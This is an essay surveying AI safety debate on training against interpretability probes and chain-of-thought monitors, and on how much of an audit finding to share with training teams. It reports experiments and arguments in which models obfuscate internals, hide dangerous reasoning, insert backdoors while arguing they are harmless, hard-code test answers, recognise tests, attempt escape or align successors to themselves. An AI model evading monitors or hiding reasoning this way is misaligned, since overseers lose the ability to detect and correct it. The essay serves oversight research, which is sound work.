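Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has studied the use of model internals in training. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that all training applies pressure to some proxy for the behaviour developers want. By convention, developers train freely on a model's behaviour, avoid training on its chain of thought, and mostly don't bother with its internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for these distinctions. He calls the objection to using internals an "isolated demand for rigor", a standard of proof that critics apply to one method but not to its rivals.

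He also expects a model's internals to help with things that are hard to specify from outside. Two models may write the same honest code, one because it is honest and the other because it has noticed it is being tested. A reward based only on the code would be the same for both, but a signal from their activations might distinguish them.

One reply in the discussion cites reward models as a precedent. A reward model that ends in a linear layer is in effect a probe on its own last activations, and developers have used such reward models in training without obvious harm to interpretability. The comparison is loose, because a reward model is normally a separate network from the model being trained. This makes it more like a probe on a frozen copy than a probe on the model in training.

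The charge of an isolated demand doesn't fit John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who also opposes training on people's ratings of a model's outputs. He argues that this rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. He would prefer to understand a model's internal concepts well enough to write a goal into it directly. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* answers that current methods are working moderately well, that writing goals into a network looks intractable, and that any later training would distort whatever developers had written.

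Bronson Schoen disagrees with Nanda, arguing that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, which comes causally before the behaviour. If the chain of thought is compromised, the developer can check the activations, which are further upstream. But if the developer trains on the activations and the bad signs disappear, nothing further upstream is left to check, and "the obvious possibility is that now you've just got obfuscated internals". Schoen's argument depends mainly on whether the developer still has a detector that was held out of training.

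Nanda replied that "held-out detector" covers many tools, which may not all fail together. Training against a probe for one concept might leave probes for other concepts intact. He is also unsure how much would be lost if they did fail, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector and regards Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards as experimental. But a lie detector that is too unreliable to certify a model may also be a bad training signal. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, models trained against weak detectors mostly learned to evade them.

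An Anthropic experiment described in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* gives Nanda's view some support. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert backdoors into code without alerting monitors. The model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors when the monitor read only the final code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. When trained against both monitors at once, the model could no longer use reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the reasoning monitor.

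Two monitors together were much harder to fool than either alone. But Sonnet 3.7 is far weaker than current models, and the researchers could interpret the result only because they knew about the backdoors. A company that trained against both monitors to fix a real fault would need another way to tell whether the model had become honest.

### Who has to prove what

Schoen expects developers to assume that a useful technique causes no obfuscation until someone proves that it does, which he considers a completely unreasonable burden of proof. He points out that Anthropic originally optimised against the chain of thought, and that OpenAI had to write a whole paper to show that this causes obfuscation. He worries most about a technique that trains against internals and seems to solve reward hacking, while nobody has a held-out detector that they are confident it hasn't compromised.

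Nanda thinks this research would be easy. He says that even if a company never checked its own product, someone else could, and he would probably assign the work to a junior researcher. But he adds that critics would have to show not only obfuscation but also that the technique fails at its purpose or that the tool it breaks is important. He thinks the case for protecting the chain of thought was easier to win because anyone can read the chain of thought and it is clearly useful.

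This seems to concede much of Schoen's prediction. If outsiders must demonstrate both the obfuscation and the tool's value, the technique may be in use before they finish. A tool that is still improving is especially hard to defend under this requirement, since most of its value lies in the future.

Nanda also offers a practical reassurance, which is that he expects frontier developers to avoid using internals for now because their training systems are highly optimised and painful to change. One commenter asked why a developer couldn't just run a probe and use its output as part of the reward. Nanda accepted that this would "only be fairly annoying", but thought that retraining the probe during a run would be much harder. A later commenter replied that the changes would take a few days at most and that regular retraining wouldn't be very hard either. A few days of engineering is unlikely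 to deter a company for long, given how much cheaper probes were than a web-searching judge in Goodfire's work on hallucinations.

### Kokotajlo's red line

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees with Nanda that there is no strong principled reason to train on behaviour and not on the chain of thought. In a comment under *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he notes that good behaviour in training is itself only a proxy for good behaviour in the high-stakes situations that matter. But he argues that developers must keep some test that shows what the model is really thinking, and never train on it or on "anything remotely similar to it". He considers the chain of thought the best candidate and would ideally keep several such tests.

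Unlike Mowshowitz's rule, this one would let a company train against its deception probe if it kept a sufficiently different tool in reserve. The difficulty is deciding which tools count as "similar". Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues report in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* that training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, or only a summary of it, can lead the model to hide dangerous reasoning on tasks it never saw in training. Using the same monitor on new tasks would therefore be too similar to serve as the reserve. A different judge from the same family might not be safe either, because Wong and colleagues' held-out judges lost accuracy along with the judge that supplied the penalty.

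The essay's author partly agrees with Kokotajlo but thinks that if developers never train on anything close to a model's reasoning in high-stakes situations, they may never get good reasoning there. The author would accept a final test that is somewhat correlated with the training signals if this let developers remove much more bad behaviour. The author compares developers to parents, who rarely leave a child untaught in some situations just to see whether the rest of the upbringing generalises.

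One commenter objected that without a held-out measure, nobody can know whether a method is more likely to produce good behaviour than hidden misbehaviour, and that a developer who gives up such a measure should admit to being in a desperate situation. The parenting analogy doesn't answer this objection, as its author partly concedes. Parents see a child in thousands of unplanned situations and hear about many others from teachers and neighbours. A company deciding whether to release a model has much less evidence.

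The commenter gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of how a reserve can erode. Versions of o3 from before safety training had much less of the garbled repetition found in the final model's reasoning. The commenter acknowledged that this doesn't prove the safety training caused the change, but visible degradation had not stopped OpenAI from using the method.

The commenter would prefer developers to leave the reasoning alone and design tasks that require the model to think through the safety rules in depth to choose the right answer. This is close to an audit-informed fix, because people change the environment and don't grade the reasoning itself. Developers would still need to check its effects, since Drori and colleagues found that training on outputs alone can change the reasoning.

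### Byrnes's conditional defence

Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that straightforward interpretability-in-the-loop training of language models is almost certainly a very bad idea. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* argues for an exception for a different design, based on his account of the human brain.

A person can feel distress on learning that a faraway friend is suffering, although nothing they can see or hear has changed. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system can respond to particular beliefs inside a learned model of the world, much as a probe responds to activations. People don't simply learn to stop having the belief, he argues, because prediction errors update beliefs, while rewards update desires, which he treats roughly as a score for each thought or plan. The reward system reads the beliefs but doesn't directly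 change them, so no gradient pushes them to become harder to read.

Byrnes doesn't think this protection is complete. In a February 2026 correction, he added that an undetected deceptive plan could still spread if it ever occurred by chance. He also thinks that some people who find innate social reactions overwhelming unconsciously learn to avoid triggering them, for example by avoiding eye contact, while still understanding that another person is angry.

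Language models have no such division between beliefs and desires. One commenter suggested creating one with gradient routing, a method that sends particular updates to particular weights. Updates derived from interpretability would then reach only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter wasn't sure that such weights exist, or that developers could create them without making the model less competitive.

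An audit-informed fix separates the signals in a weaker sense, because only the engineers see the probe's score. But when the model trains in the repaired environment, the updates can still change any weight, including those that produce the activations the probe reads. Although this training does not specifically push the activations to evade the probe, no constraint stops it from changing them.

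#### Penalties that bypass the gradient

Byrnes's argument resembles the narrower claim that, in language models, a probe's score does less damage in the reward than in the loss. A comment under *No, detached linear probes won't save us* explains the reasoning. Suppose someone multiplied every weight matrix that reads from the residual stream, the channel through which a model's layers share information, by a matrix A, and every matrix that writes to it by the inverse of A. The two changes would cancel, so the model would behave as before, but its concepts would lie along new directions and the old probe would no longer work. A penalty in the reward doesn't push the model towards such a change, because it only favours actions during which the probe doesn't fire.

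A commenter on Nanda's post nevertheless expected reinforcement learning to be worse for the tools. The commenter guessed that training with a gradient through one probe would most likely defeat only that probe, while evasion learned through rewards would generalise to more probes.

Both could be right. A model may most easily lower a particular probe's score by moving its activations away from that probe's direction, a shift that a new probe can detect. A model that has to change its actions instead may learn to write text that seems innocent to many probes at once. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises *The Obfuscation Atlas*, an experiment by the research group FAR that found both kinds of evasion in models that had learned to hard-code test answers. Some models' internal representations shifted until the probes stopped firing, and others justified the hard-coding in their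 output. Training produced honest models when the penalty was large enough and the limit on how far the model could change was tight enough.

### Why developers need to learn what an audit found

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger's case for acting on audits rests on the expectation that models' behaviour will reveal less over time. The misaligned behaviour developers have found so far was easy to detect, partly because models wrote down their bad reasoning. More capable models will be better at acting aligned in evaluations, but Hubinger sees no similar reason for them to get better at not thinking about what they are doing. Interpretability could therefore let developers keep noticing problems, changing the training and checking again after behaviour no longer reveals those problems.

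That loop works only if the people who change the training learn something from the audit. The commenter who ranked the four responses to an "evilness detector" likewise saw no point in building one if nobody acts on its results.

Developers can also act on a finding by withholding the model instead of repairing it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more open to training away careless work and reward hacking than scheming, and argues that developers should probably not deploy a model they have caught scheming. A tool used only for such decisions still protects people, provided the company would really cancel a release.

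To make the loop trustworthy, Hubinger proposes practising on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given faults. Researchers would build some whose misalignment only interpretability can detect, then try fixes on them. Because they know what the fault is, they can tell whether a fix worked. He expects such advance testing to supply the strongest evidence that a training method is safe once developers can no longer evaluate the results directly. The strength of that evidence will depend on how closely the planted faults resemble those that arise on their own.

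A commenter was more optimistic about ordinary iteration, arguing that engineers use what they learn from a fallen bridge to build the next one. Hubinger replied that a misaligned model may help design its successor and could align that successor to itself. The developers might then never see the failure they were supposed to learn from.

### When the loop misleads

Redwood Research warns that developers can accidentally put pressure on properties they meant to keep out of training, even when no tool's score enters the reward. If they select against the reward hacking they observe, they may push the model "to misbehave in ways that are more likely to slip through". Repeatedly closing only the coding model's visible loopholes would have this effect. Training on honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave), or on examples that merely look like them, may also make the model better at recognising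 tests.

Some critics doubt that developers can iterate on audit findings at all, because they usually can't tell whether they have fixed the fault or trained away the signal. A researcher who favours iteration accepted that it is tricky and takes careful thought and some paranoia about what might be going on. Another critic argued that when people don't deeply understand a problem, changing the training environment can hide it as easily as training against the audit tool.

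"Just as easily" is too strong for faults that people can inspect. If engineers find that the model could reach the test file, they can explain why it cheated, predict what will happen when they move the file, and check the prediction without the probe. The critic's point is stronger for a general disposition to deceive. If nobody knows where the disposition came from, changing the mix of training data is a guess, and the audit may be the only evidence that the guess was right.

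### What to tell the people who make the repair

A company can also limit how much of a finding it shares with its training team. More detail allows a better repair, but gives the team, or an AI agent working for it, more to optimise against.

| What the training team receives | Repair it permits | New search it invites |
|---|---|---|
| A pass or fail | Restarting, or undoing the latest change | Trying variants until one passes |
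| A description of the fault | Changing the environment, the data or the model's written principles | Building a new measure from the description and training on it |
| Individual flagged examples | Finding the loophole and correcting similar data | Fixing only those cases, or fitting a copy of the detector |
| The tool itself | Tracing the fault to a mechanism or to training data | Penalising its score, or running thousands of automated trials |

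#### A pass or fail

Beren Millidge, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, treats repeated tuning as a form of the multiple comparisons problem in statistics. He suggests that models should receive scrutiny in proportion to how many rounds of fine-tuning they have gone through. Suppose an audit has a 5% chance of passing a model that still cheats, because of which scenarios it happens to include. A team that tries ten useless repairs then has a 40% chance of seeing at least one pass the audit. The standard Bonferroni correction would divide the permitted error rate by ten, to 0.5%. If the team ran enough extra scenarios to reach that rate, its chance of being misled across all ten repairs would be about 5%.

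Extra scenarios reduce bad luck but don't remove blind spots, so Millidge's other suggestion may matter more. The company would keep a set of interpretability tools that it never trains against, and abort the whole process if any of them is triggered. However, with five independent tools that each wrongly flag 5% of sound models, false alarms would make the company abandon about 23% of its good runs. It also wouldn't learn what to change, and would be under pressure to find out.

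A pass-or-fail result can still steer training if the team sees it often enough. A commenter on one developer's system card described the developer running the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and using the results to guide the model towards passing most of them. The commenter suspected that the developer had an unstated rule to stop training once the results looked acceptable.

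#### A description

Outside audits often produce descriptions. When Anthropic assessed OpenAI's models, a Claude-based agent generated thousands of simulated interactions, and staff judged them using summaries and their own reading. Anthropic published its findings in general terms, for instance that o3 often did as well as or better than Anthropic's best public models on most of the evaluations, but refused requests somewhat more often. OpenAI could look for the cause of the refusals, but it didn't have the audit agent's judgements to use as a reward.

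A written description of a finding can still end up being used to score the model in training. If an audit reports that "the model reads expected answers from the test file", an engineer could move the file, or could have an AI judge deduct points for any answer that fits the description. That judge would check for the same thing as the original monitor and might share its blind spots. Kokotajlo's line would rule out using the judge if it were similar enough to the monitor. One sensible precaution is for auditors to describe in detail what the model did and say little about how they noticed it.

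#### Flagged examples

Examples are the most useful finding when the cause is a bug, because engineers can replay the attempt and see what happened. They also have uses besides training. *Catching AIs red-handed*, an essay that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* draws on, considers what a company can do after it catches a model trying to escape. The company can study which safeguards caught the attempt, run improved monitors over old logs to look for earlier attempts, and check whether newly trained models would go along with the same plan.

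But a team with enough flagged and unflagged examples could train its own classifier to imitate the auditor's probe. A penalty based on that classifier would be almost as harmful as one based on the probe itself.

An auditor can reduce this risk by holding back whole kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic used such a split for another purpose when it built a model with a hidden objective of pleasing reward models. Researchers trained the model to exploit 47 known errors in how reward models score answers, then tested whether it also exploited five others, which would show that it had learned something more general than how to exploit those 47.

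An auditor could also test a repair by withholding some findings. Suppose the coding model cheats in ten ways and the auditor tells the engineers about eight. If the repair removed a general tendency to cheat, the other two should also become rarer. If they continue unchanged, the repair was narrow, though it may still have worked well for the eight that the engineers knew about.

#### The tool itself

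Direct access permits the most precise repairs. Xiao and Aranguri used the model's activations to trace a fault that nobody had been looking for to mislabelled training pairs, which they could not have done from a pass-or-fail result. But direct access also makes every kind of search easy, including gradient-based search.

*Closed-Source Evaluations* argues that evaluations should be kept secret because tripwires stop working when developers train models to avoid them, and because current interpretability tools "melt under slight optimization pressure". The experiments only partly support the second claim, since some probes survived training and others did not. Secrecy hides the auditor's particular test cases, labels and thresholds, but it gives limited protection against a developer who has the model's weights and can train similar probes.

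Outsiders have good reasons to want audit tools disclosed, because they can't judge a clean result from a tool they know nothing about. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers publish standard evaluations of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning and, where appropriate, report the results in model cards. An auditor could partly meet the needs for both openness and secrecy by publishing its method and error rates while withholding the test items it will use next.

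#### Rules in use

No developer or auditor appears to have published a rule on how much of an audit finding its training teams may see. Google's policy on monitor signals comes close, but it restricts what enters the training signal and lets engineers read the flagged attempts. The Frontier Model Forum's recommendation against training reasoning to look nice also concerns the training signal.

In the exercise with the hidden objective, Anthropic strictly kept the teams auditing the model from knowing what the team that trained it had done. A disclosure rule would need a barrier in the other direction, to keep the people who repair the model from learning about the auditors' tools. The company would then lose some of the speed that makes an internal audit team useful.
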